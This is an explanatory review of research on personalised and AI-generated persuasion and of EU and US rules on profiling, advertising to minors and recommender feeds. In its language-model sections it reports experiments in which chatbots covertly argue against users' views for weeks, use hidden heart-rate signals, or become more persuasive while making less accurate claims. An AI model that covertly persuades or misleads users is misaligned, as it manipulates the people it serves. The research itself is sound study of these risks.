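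Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised the delivery objection in 2018, and Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. Other critics argued that the original findings refuted psychological targeting, but the researchers disputed this in a separate letter (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to Sharp et al*). The published counts indicate that fit mattered in these campaigns but give little evidence that matching beat the best single advertisement, which is a narrower conclusion than either side's. If delivery did cause part of the difference, the platform's own profiles still contributed by selecting the audience.

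### Choosing among political advertisements

Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues made the stricter comparison in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). Microtargeting means using detailed personal data to match political messages to voters. According to MIT News' *Study*, more than 23,000 people first saw either basic information about a policy or one of many video advertisements about it. The policies were the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody.

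The researchers used these results to train a model that predicted which advertisement would work best on whom. They then tested it on more than 5,000 further participants, who saw the model's choice, the best single advertisement, a random one, or only the basic information. The model based its choice on between one and four personal characteristics.

Choosing each person's advertisement by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Adding characteristics such as age or moral values brought no further benefit. The gain from targeting varied substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that modelled a less common kind of campaign.

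Adding a characteristic to a profile helps only if it changes which message is best for someone, and each addition makes that harder to estimate because fewer people share the same profile. Suppose a campaign tests 20 advertisements on 12,000 people, or 600 people for each advertisement. Dividing the audience in two by party leaves about 300 people for each estimate. Dividing it by four yes-or-no characteristics creates 16 groups and leaves about 38 people for each estimate. A company with millions of recorded responses would be less limited by this, so the result doesn't rule out gains from detailed profiles on a large platform.

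### Messages written by language models

Tappin and colleagues could only choose among finished advertisements, whereas a language model can write a new message for each reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 participants' self-reported characteristics, such as age, gender, religion and politics. Each participant then read a message of about 200 words that used their own characteristics, false characteristics or no characteristics. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion compared with a control group.

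| Issue | Matched | Mismatched | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| All issues | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

The results on NATO show why the choice of comparison matters. The generic message did significantly better than the matched one, as it also did for sanctions on China. But matched messages on NATO moved people almost six times as far as mismatched ones, a statistically significant difference, so a study with only those two groups would have made microtargeting appear to work.

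Across all issues, matched messages did 1.37 points worse than generic ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The reported p-value of 0.226 implies an interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.9 points. The result is therefore consistent with a small benefit from tailoring, but not with one much larger than a seventh of the generic message's effect. Messages that used nine characteristics did no better than messages that used one.

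Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best arguments on these issues may depend little on who is reading. GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups believe. It may also reduce each group to its most common view, which could make a message read like a stereotype. Participants noticed the tailoring slightly. Those who read matched messages were 4.3 points more likely than those who read generic ones to say the message would persuade people somewhat similar to themselves.

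*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, argues that researchers should ask which method works best and by how much, rather than whether personalisation can help, because a system with a profile has strictly more options than one without. This is right in principle, since a sender with a profile can still use the generic message whenever that is better. But a system told to tailor its messages may do so even when a generic one would work better, as GPT-4 apparently did on NATO and China.

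Some studies do find that tailoring makes messages more persuasive. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), people rated political advertisements that matched their personality as slightly more persuasive. Stafford replotted data from this research in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* and found that the choice of advertisement made a much larger difference than personalisation did. If so, a campaign would gain more from testing its messages than from profiling its audience.

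*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations in two experiments with 658 and 642 participants, who read six social media posts from charities and could give away some or all of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 or human writers wrote the posts, which were either generic or tailored to one of 24 groups defined by age, sex, politics and religiosity. Posts with false personalisation were tailored to a profile unlike the reader's, so a young, left-wing, non-religious woman might see one meant for an older, right-wing, religious man.

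One experiment found that false personalisation made messages less effective, and the other found that accurate personalisation made them more effective. This is weak support for tailoring, since neither effect appeared clearly in both experiments. A nearly opposite profile is also a worse mismatch than a typical profiling error.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements written by a language model with advertisements written by people. In its first experiment, 400 people compared advertisements tailored to openness or neuroticism and chose the model's versions 51.1 per cent of the time, practically a tie. In the second, 800 people compared advertisements based on general appeals and chose the model's versions 59.1 per cent of the time. Neither experiment compared a tailored advertisement with a generic one, so the figures don't show whether tailoring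 made the model's advertisements better or worse.

### Debates with and without personal data

A conversation gives a persuader more chances to use what it knows about the other person. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), participants debated an issue over several rounds with either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, one side received basic information about the other, such as age and political affiliation. In the version published in 2025, excluding ties, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64 per cent of the time, equivalent to 81 per cent higher odds.

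GPT-4 without the personal data also did better than people, but by less, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.31). As in the X experiment, proving that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive takes a direct comparison, here between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. The 64 per cent figure comes from a comparison with people, so it doesn't prove this, although readers often take these results as proof.

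*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies and found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. Only one estimate, from 300 participants in Salvi's experiment, involved personalisation, so the pooled result doesn't measure what tailoring adds.

In the largest experiments, personalisation increased persuasion less than extra training or changes to the models' instructions did. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports conversations between 19 language models and 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changes to their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. The methods that increased persuasion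 also made the models' claims less accurate. A chatbot can therefore mislead people effectively without a profile of them, and a regulator who looked only for misuse of profiles would miss this.

### Hidden signals from the body

Two experiments from November 2026 tested influence that participants didn't know about. Neither used a profile built from past behaviour.

In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset and held four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of the conversations, the headset sent the person's heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot after each turn. Participants learned about this only halfway through. The system used live signals and resting averages from the session and had no stored record of the person's tastes or history.

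Before participants knew about the signals, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it received them (95 per cent interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all the conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it received the signals than when it didn't (0.06 to 1.07). People moved at least one point towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and in 12 of 46 without them.

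These effects are large, but the sample was very small, and the signals may not have caused them. When the chatbot received the signals, it also received instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It then asked fewer questions, with a question mark in 68 per cent of its replies compared with 92 per cent otherwise. The instructions alone might have made it more assertive. Researchers could test this by keeping the instructions but secretly supplying another person's heart rate. If the correct signals still had a larger effect, the difference would have to come from their match to the person.

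### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters to use it. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever a related subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

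| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in SD | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The researchers used one fact about each person, their earlier survey answer on basic income, to determine which side the chatbot argued. People in all three groups could also upload preferences from another chatbot. The experiment therefore measures the effect of covert persuasion and provides little evidence about what a richer profile would add.

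Many participants received little or no persuasion. Basic income came up in about 3.4 per cent of the treated group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about economics. When it did come up, the sentences about it totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

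Low exposure only partly explains why the effect was small. Adjusting for the people who never heard the assigned argument raises the estimate only to 0.068 SD. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the subject received more than twice as much persuasion as those with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. The effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, but 0.059 SD when the researchers extended the period to seven days. The effect may have faded instead of building up, but the comparison is only suggestive because the researchers defined these groups by what people did after the experiment began.

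The covert approach also made participants slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less inclined to keep using it. A company could use more forceful instructions or special training, which might work better but would be easier to notice. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm opinions, and they would expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

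### Why the results differ

Most of the language-model experiments used questionnaires to measure people's traits, but a platform usually has to infer them, and its errors reduce the gain from tailoring. In the charity example, if the charity classifies a share a of people correctly, the effect of tailoring is 4a + 2(1 − a). This exceeds the strong generic message's effect of 3.8 only if a is above 90 per cent.

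Kosinski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between predicted and measured openness. If both scores follow a bell curve, predictions that accurate would put only about 64 per cent of people on the correct side of the average. Tailoring would then achieve 3.3 points, less than the generic message. Matz and colleagues reduced this problem by selecting people with especially informative Likes. They suggest that a full behavioural history would work better than the single Like they used, which is plausible but needs testing against the best generic message. Behaviour may also reveal things that no questionnaire asks about, such as which offers someone has accepted before.

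Repeated use of a chatbot can also change people without a profile. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Depending on the group, the chatbot had access to earlier conversations, the person's answers to a long survey, or no personal information. People's sense of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated use, though personalisation did affect some attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information. Without the group that had no personalisation, the researchers could have mistaken the effects of repeated use for effects of the profile.

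Repeated contact also lets a seller learn from its mistakes. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that Facebook can see whether someone bought a product and keep improving its targeting, whereas campaigns rarely find out how people voted. None of the language-model experiments on political messages gave the system months of feedback about the same person, so they are better evidence about a single tailored message than about a shop that has tested offers on a customer for years.

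Purchases and opinions are also hard to compare. In the beauty campaign, a relative gain of 54 per cent amounted to about 5 extra purchases per 100,000 people. This still mattered to the retailer, which spent about £8 on advertising per purchase with matched advertisements and between £10 and £16 with mismatched ones. In an opinion experiment, a message can move the average opinion by several points without anyone spending money or acting on the change. Ratings of persuasiveness are even further from behaviour, since someone can admire an argument and remain unconvinced.

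The effect of tailoring also depends on the subject. Velez and colleagues note that in Tappin's experiments, even random advertisements changed views on basic income, but only microtargeted ones clearly changed views on immigration. Tailoring may help more when an argument that attracts one group puts off another.

These averages provide little evidence about exploitation, because none of the experiments selected people for a weakness and tested a message that took advantage of it. Matz and colleagues warn that an advertiser could aim casino advertisements at people whose traits are associated with problem gambling. The advertiser could show them all the same advertisement, as the lender in the auction example could with people in debt. Weak results for tailored wording therefore don't show that choosing the audience is harmless.

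Researchers could test for exploitation directly by recruiting people in debt and randomly showing each of them one of three versions of the same loan offer: one matched to their profile, one mismatched, or the best generic version. Everyone could cancel at no cost. A few weeks later, the researchers could explain the full terms and ask who still wanted the loan. If the matched version led more people to accept a loan they later regretted than the generic version did, the profile would have helped to exploit them.

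## Testing limits on what a profile may contain and be used for

European law bars platforms from using some kinds of data for advertising, protects minors from advertisements based on profiling, and entitles users of the largest platforms to a feed that doesn't depend on a profile. Engineers can go further by storing less data or removing traits from embeddings. Auditors and researchers have mostly tested whether companies comply with such limits and how much the limits lower accuracy. They have much less often tested whether the limits reduce influence or harm.

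### What European law covers

The rules share the definition of profiling in Article 4(4) of the GDPR, which covers automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyse or predict their performance at work, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. Using an embedding to predict what someone will respond to fits this definition, even if the embedding's numbers have no labels.

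Lawyers disagree about whether the limits on profiling cover information that people volunteer. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *The EU Digital Services Act*, say that if someone declares that they are gay and a company targets advertisements on that basis, the company has arguably not evaluated anything, so the limits don't apply. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, reject this kind of argument because the definition of profiling depends on what a company does with data, not how it got them. On the first view, a platform might be free to show slimming advertisements to a teenager who had ticked "dieting" in a list of interests.

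Article 26(3) of the DSA bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special categories of data. These are genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The GDPR allows companies to use such data for advertising with a person's explicit consent, but the DSA's ban applies even with that consent.

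How far the ban reaches depends on what counts as "using" the data. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a social network that records visits to a page of kosher recipes and lets advertisers target people interested in recipes. No advertiser has selected anyone by religion, but the network holds data suggesting who is Jewish. They think the ban applies even here, and note that the EU's Court of Justice interprets sensitive data broadly. If they are right, the legality of much behavioural advertising is in doubt, because Kosinski and colleagues found that ordinary Likes predict sexuality and politics. On a narrower reading, which they find less convincing, a platform breaks the ban only if it lets advertisers target the sensitive category itself.

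Debt and bereavement are not special categories on either reading. The ban also does not cover advertisements matched to a page instead of a person, such as slimming pills beside a post about eating disorders. This exception matters more in a personalised feed than on an ordinary website, because the recommender may have used the profile to select the post.

Article 28(2) of the EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing users advertisements based on profiling when they are "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. If they offer several ways of ordering items, users must be able to switch between them at any time, from the part of the interface where the items appear. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option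 that isn't based on profiling for each recommender system. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius believe this requirement also covers the selection of advertisements.

The EU's AI Act, whose bans have applied since February 2025, addresses exploitation more directly. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system aims to materially distort behaviour or has that effect, and the distortion causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can therefore break them without intending to. The Commission's guidelines give an example much like the loan case, in which an algorithm targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in a dire financial situation.

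The table applies these rules to two adults from earlier examples.

| Rule | Loan advertisement for a person in debt | Grief videos for a bereaved person |
|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 26(3) | Allowed, unless the profile also uses sensitive data such as health | Doesn't apply, because the videos aren't advertisements |
| DSA Article 38 | The person can switch profiling off, if the rule covers advertisements | The person can switch profiling off |
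| AI Act, vulnerabilities | Banned if the system exploits the debt and significant harm is likely | Unclear whether bereavement is a "social situation" |

The only rule that clearly helps the bereaved viewer is the one that requires them to find a setting and change it.

### Proposals and American state laws

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 to replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. It was still a proposal in December. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 12 would extend the DSA's two advertising bans to traders outside online platforms. Article 13 would prohibit profile-based prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out.

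The European Commission's draft *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is narrower than the Commission's plans. Its explanatory text describes a mandate to tackle online profiling, especially where companies exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. The option preferred in the impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits those vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't contain one, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A person in debt targeted by such advertising would still have to rely on the AI Act or on general rules about unfairness.

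Two changes would make those general rules somewhat more useful. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome a clarification that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision, so consumer law can apply even if nobody buys anything. They also welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, but the circumstance must be grave enough to impair the person's judgement. Recent bereavement might qualify. Ordinary tiredness or loneliness probably wouldn't, even though a system could use a profile to detect and act on either.

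Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act covers features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Act would mainly require companies to let users turn them off. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and another, the KIDS Act, are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative part of EU legislation. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer's experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal tedious and people blamed the law.

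The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, would set a minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account and allow limited accounts under parental control from 13 (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, stresses that the age limit is a small part of a draft with more than 40 articles, many of them on how services for children must be designed. Until Parliament and the member states agree on the Act, platforms have only the DSA's general duty to keep minors safe and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines include adapting recommender systems to reduce minors' exposure to harmful content, but they aren't binding (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*).

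Some American states have gone further than the EU on feeds for minors. A California law from 2024 prohibits platforms from showing an "addictive feed" to users they know to be under 18 without a parent's consent. An addictive feed is, roughly, one that selects or orders other users' posts using information about the person or their device. Posts from accounts the minor follows are exempt. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand. As passed, the law also requires platforms to establish users' ages from 1 January 2027. New York passed a similar law in 2024, which was to take effect 180 days after the attorney general completed the detailed rules. Her office published draft rules in September 2025.

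These laws make the feed without a profile the default for minors, whereas under Article 38 users have to ask for it. When a state introduces such a default on a fixed date, researchers can compare its teenagers with those in similar states before and after the change.

### Advertisements that the law doesn't count

In December 2025, Solarova and colleagues tested whether TikTok complies with the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. They ran pairs of artificial accounts from German internet addresses. The two accounts in each pair had the same gender and interest, but one listed an age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The small age gap made it less likely that generational differences in taste would explain the results.

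On the first day, each account searched for its subject and watched relevant videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, until it had watched 25 or considered 51. For the next ten days, it scrolled through the For You feed for an hour a day, at the same time as its partner. It watched, liked and bookmarked videos on its subject as before and skipped the rest. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because their classifier did poorly on the satire and Pakistani politics that filled the pair's feeds. The other three pairs saw 7,095 videos.

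A model that processes both images and text classified the videos by commercial status. Formal advertisements carry TikTok's own "Ad" or "Sponsored" label. Disclosed posts carry a label that the creator switched on, such as "Paid partnership". Undisclosed posts promote something without any such label. In a sample of 113 videos, the model's classifications matched one human annotator's 90 per cent of the time and the other's 88 per cent.

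It found commercial content in 1,346 videos, which made up 11 per cent of what the minors saw and 23 per cent of what the adults saw. Only in the beauty pair did the minor see a higher share than the adult, at 26 per cent compared with 23 per cent. The next table shows the share of commercial videos that matched each account's interest. The baseline is the share on the same subject among accounts of the same age group with other interests.

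| Account | Formal advertisements that matched | Baseline | Other commercial posts that matched | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 1 of 21 (5%) | 29% | 136 of 148 (92%) | 6% |
| Beauty, 21 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 17% | 154 of 240 (64%) | 4% |
| Fitness, 17 | None shown | 4% | 40 of 45 (89%) | 5% |
| Fitness, 20 | 58 of 301 (19%) | 9% | 214 of 233 (92%) | 25% |
| Gaming, 16 | 3 of 7 (43%) | 10% | 41 of 44 (93%) | 0% |
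| Gaming, 21 | 49 of 208 (24%) | 9% | 82 of 93 (88%) | 1% |

Solarova and colleagues measure profiling as the share of advertisements that match an account's interest, minus the baseline. They conclude that formal advertisements to minors were not profiled and that TikTok complies with Article 28(2). TikTok showed minors far fewer of these advertisements than adults (28 compared with 515), but the evidence that it didn't profile minors is weaker. Four of the 28 (14 per cent) matched the minor's interest, compared with 21 per cent for adults. With so few advertisements, the true share for minors could be from about 6 to 31 per cent. The gaming account shows a significant effect of 33 points, which the researchers discount because it is based on seven advertisements.

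For other commercial posts, the effect was 84 to 93 points among minors and 60 to 87 points among adults, so the figures for minors were only 1.1 to 1.4 times as high. They were higher in all three pairs, but chance alone would produce that one time in eight. The figures for minors were also five to eight times the 10 to 16 points for formal advertisements to adults, which the law allows, but that comparison changes both the user's age and the kind of content. The audit therefore shows that commercial posts by creators follow a user's interests very closely at either age, but it is only weak evidence that TikTok profiles minors more.

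The close match is to be expected when a recommender sends beauty videos to someone who likes them all, since some of those videos are commercial. Nothing suggests that TikTok looked for commercial posts to show these accounts. But the minor's profile still determines which sales pitches she sees, which the ban is meant to prevent.

The gap exists because Article 3(r) of the DSA counts a message as an advertisement only if the platform presents it "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information". Suppose a cosmetics brand pays an influencer €1,000 to praise a lipstick. TikTok receives nothing for promoting the video, so the video is not an advertisement and TikTok may use a 16-year-old's profile to recommend it. If the brand also pays TikTok €50 to promote the video, the ban applies. The European Commission (2026) told Parliament that another EU law, the Audiovisual Media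 Services Directive, restricts the profiling of minors by video platforms. But the directive's wording covers only data gathered for age checks and parental controls, not viewing histories.

Labels did little to narrow the gap, because 223 of the minors' 237 commercial posts that were not formal advertisements had no label. The DSA requires TikTok to give creators a way to declare such posts, and TikTok does so.

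The audit used only one account for each combination of age and interest, so it can't show how much feeds vary between similar users. Its significance tests also wrongly treat every video as independent. Each account had a single interest and liked everything related to it, so real teenagers would probably see a weaker match. The classifier's mistakes matter less. Ordinary make-up videos wrongly flagged as commercial would count as matches, but if they made up a tenth of the beauty account's 148 posts, removing them would lower the matching share only from 92 to 91 per cent.

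Solarova and colleagues propose defining advertising by its commercial purpose, as older EU laws do, and extending the ban on profiling minors to everything that definition covers. They would also require platforms to find and label undisclosed posts, which would be hard to do with a model like the researchers' own. If 110 of every 1,000 videos were commercial and the model classified 90 per cent of each kind correctly, it would catch 99 commercial videos and wrongly flag 89 others, so almost half of the flagged videos would not be commercial. Platforms can probably do better with their own data, but a regulator would need to know the platforms' error rates before requiring penalties for creators.

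The Digital Fairness Act would close only part of the gap. It would require influencers to label each commercial post, but its ban on profiled advertising would not apply to platforms that the DSA already covers. TikTok could apparently keep recommending the lipstick video to a 16-year-old based on her profile, as long as the video was labeled.

### A feed without a profile

When the DSA began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, TikTok added a setting that replaces personalised videos in For You with videos popular in the user's area and around the world. Facebook and Instagram let people in the EU see Stories and Reels only from accounts they follow, newest first. A list of popular videos does not use the user's past behaviour, but a feed of followed accounts can still reflect the profile if the user found those accounts through recommendations, as happened in the experiment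 on X.

The DSA doesn't require platforms to publish how many people use these options. In the X experiment, 24 per cent of participants were already using the chronological feed. But X displays that feed as a tab beside For You, so the figure doesn't indicate how many people would look for a similar option in a settings menu.

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok. Both used a standard derived from financial auditing, in which auditors inspect documents, interview staff and check that a control exists and works at the time of the audit.

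| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users choose how the feed works | Compared results before and after changing the options | Checked that the options were available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| No profiled advertisements to minors | Said the platform sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", with no figures | Accepted the age users had stated | Gave no opinion on the protection of minors, because of the Commission's open case |
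| No advertisements profiled on sensitive data | Checked the list of targeting options open to advertisers | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for their data | Tested that the system blocked forbidden keywords |

None of these checks could detect an inferred trait. The auditors looked at what advertisers could select but did not test the platform's own predictions, which were enough to find people in debt in the auction example.

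Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok got worse conclusions where KPMG admitted what it could not establish, while YouTube and Meta got passing conclusions on claims backed by little evidence. This gives auditors a reason to disclose less about the limits of their work. The criticism rests on the public versions of the reports, and confidential annexes may describe stronger tests. The researchers also specialise in the remedy they favour, audits with artificial accounts, though the paired audit fairly demonstrates what such audits can add.

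A Dutch court soon reached a different conclusion from EY, which had reported that the options on Facebook and Instagram were "directly and easily accessible". The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, complaining that it made the feed without profiling hard to find and that the apps returned to the profiled feed when people reopened them. In October 2025, shortly before a national election, the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to offer Dutch users a direct and simple choice and to keep each user's choice until the user changed it. The penalty for not complying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal. The judgment was provisional, made in urgent proceedings, and it concerned freedom of choice, so the court did not need evidence that the profiled feed had persuaded or harmed anybody.

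An auditor could test whether a feed really ignores the profile once profiling is turned off. They would build up different histories on two groups of accounts, say beauty and gaming, and then turn profiling off on all of them. If two beauty accounts share 60 of their next 100 videos, a beauty account and a gaming account should also share about 60. If they share only 20, the platform is still using their histories. The accounts must have the same language and location and follow nobody, since a feed can legitimately depend on language, location and who the user follows.

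It is much less clear that switching protects people. The chronological-feed experiments come closest to testing this, and in them turning off the algorithm had little or no measurable effect on political attitudes. However, they did not test TikTok's list of popular videos or select people with a known weakness. Official audits do not measure such effects either. The Commission's preliminary findings on addictive design cover Facebook and Instagram as well as TikTok, according to Spider's Web's *Unia uderza w uzależniające aplikacje. Skończy się bezmyślne przewijanie* (2026). The findings treat the personalised feed as one of several features that act together. If the features do act together, removing the profile but keeping endless scrolling may achieve less than a test of the profile alone would suggest.

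There is better evidence on the drawbacks of limiting profile data. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2024), Sun, Yuan and colleagues removed personal data from the homepage recommendations of several hundred thousand randomly chosen Alibaba customers. The recommendations then concentrated on popular products, and clicks and purchases fell sharply. Sellers of niche products lost most. The experiment measured sales but not whether customers would have been glad of their purchases or regretted them. A shop could learn more about this by also comparing how much each group returned. If the customers with personalized recommendations bought twice as much but sent back five times as much, a good part of the extra sales would be of doubtful value to them.

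### Using less data and keeping it for less time

Other limits allow the profile but restrict what goes into it. Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies to use only the personal data they need for a purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. In October 2024, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the Court of Justice ruled that Meta may not use all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising without limiting how long it uses the data or which types it uses. The court didn't specify how many months are acceptable.

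In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) tried to make data minimisation testable by giving recommenders only part of each person's history and measuring how much accuracy fell. The average loss could be small, but some users lost much more than others. If one person in ten loses half the accuracy of their recommendations and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is 5 per cent. A company that cuts data until average accuracy begins to fall may therefore serve people with unusual tastes badly. The test was offline and measured accuracy, so it does not show whether smaller profiles make people harder to exploit.

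Such limits can be costly for advertisers. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2022) compared campaigns that used data from outside Meta's apps, such as purchases on an advertiser's website, with campaigns that didn't. Without these data, the typical advertiser paid about 37 per cent more for each additional customer. That increase hurts a small shop that depends on finding a few interested people, but it would equally hurt the expensive lender in the auction example, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two.

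The evidence on retention is mixed. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, found little sign that results became less accurate when search engines kept people's past searches for shorter periods. Feeds may depend more on long histories. In the *KuaFu* test, extending profiles from one year to two and refreshing them more often raised sales by 1.37 per cent, so a regulator who ordered a similar service to return to one year could expect it to lose at most about that share of its sales.

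Shorter retention would have helped the user whose distress score stayed at 0.69 after three videos. If the company deleted records after 30 days and recomputed the profile from the rest, the score would return to its earlier level once the records of those videos were deleted. Deleting the records without recomputing the profile would not change the score, because the stored vector would remain.

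But keeping less viewing history also makes a profile more sensitive to one bad evening. Three distressing videos gave a distress score of only 0.03 in the plain average over 100 videos, but they would give 0.3 if the company kept only the last ten. The episode drops out of the profile sooner, but until then it raises the score ten times as much, when the person may be least able to resist. An assessor should therefore test a retention limit in the days just after a change in behaviour as well as months later.

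### Removing a trait from the profile

A company can also keep the history and remove a sensitive trait from the embedding. The simplest method finds the direction w in which the trait varies, with length 1, and subtracts the user's component in that direction:

u′ = u − (u · w)w

In the cooking and distress example, w = (0, 1), so the user's profile changes from (0.6, 0.69) to (0.6, 0). The predicted response to a pure distress video falls from 0.69 to 0, and the system stops recommending such videos on the basis of the profile. This also happens to a bereaved user who found the videos comforting.

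Real traits are rarely confined to one direction. Suppose the embedding has a third number for late-night viewing, which is 0.8 for most grieving users and 0.2 for most others. Removing the distress direction doesn't change this number, so anyone who knows the pattern can still use it to identify grieving users. Removing late-night viewing too would make recommendations worse for nurses on night shifts.

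More advanced methods train the recommender against a second model that tries to guess the trait, and reward the recommender when the guess fails. Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) did this for gender in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, using film and music data. Gender became much harder to predict from the embeddings, and recommendations lost only a little accuracy. They did not measure whether recommendations changed in ways that mattered to users.

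If the opposing model fails to guess a trait during training, that is also weak evidence that the trait has been removed. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained models on tweets until the opposing model could do no better than chance. A new classifier trained on the same embeddings still predicted the traits well above chance. An auditor should therefore train several new classifiers after the company has finished, rather than accept the company's own score.

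After a legal settlement over discrimination in 2019, Facebook offered advertisers of housing, jobs and credit a tool that found people similar to their existing customers without using age, gender and certain other characteristics. In a test outside the laboratory, *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) compared this tool with the ordinary version. When the original list of customers leaned towards one gender or age group, the restricted tool's audiences leaned almost as far as the ordinary tool's, evidently because other behaviour revealed the same information. Deleting an "in debt" label, or even a whole debt score, may therefore hardly change who sees an advert for an expensive loan.

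Testing what the system does is therefore more informative than listing what its inputs leave out. For the loan, the company could compare how often people in debt and other people see the advertisement before and after the removal. It would have to know who is in debt, just as it needs to know some users' gender to remove gender. A strict ban on holding sensitive data would make both the removal and the check harder, unless volunteers gave the information to an independent auditor who kept it from the company.

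## Testing user controls, labels and warnings

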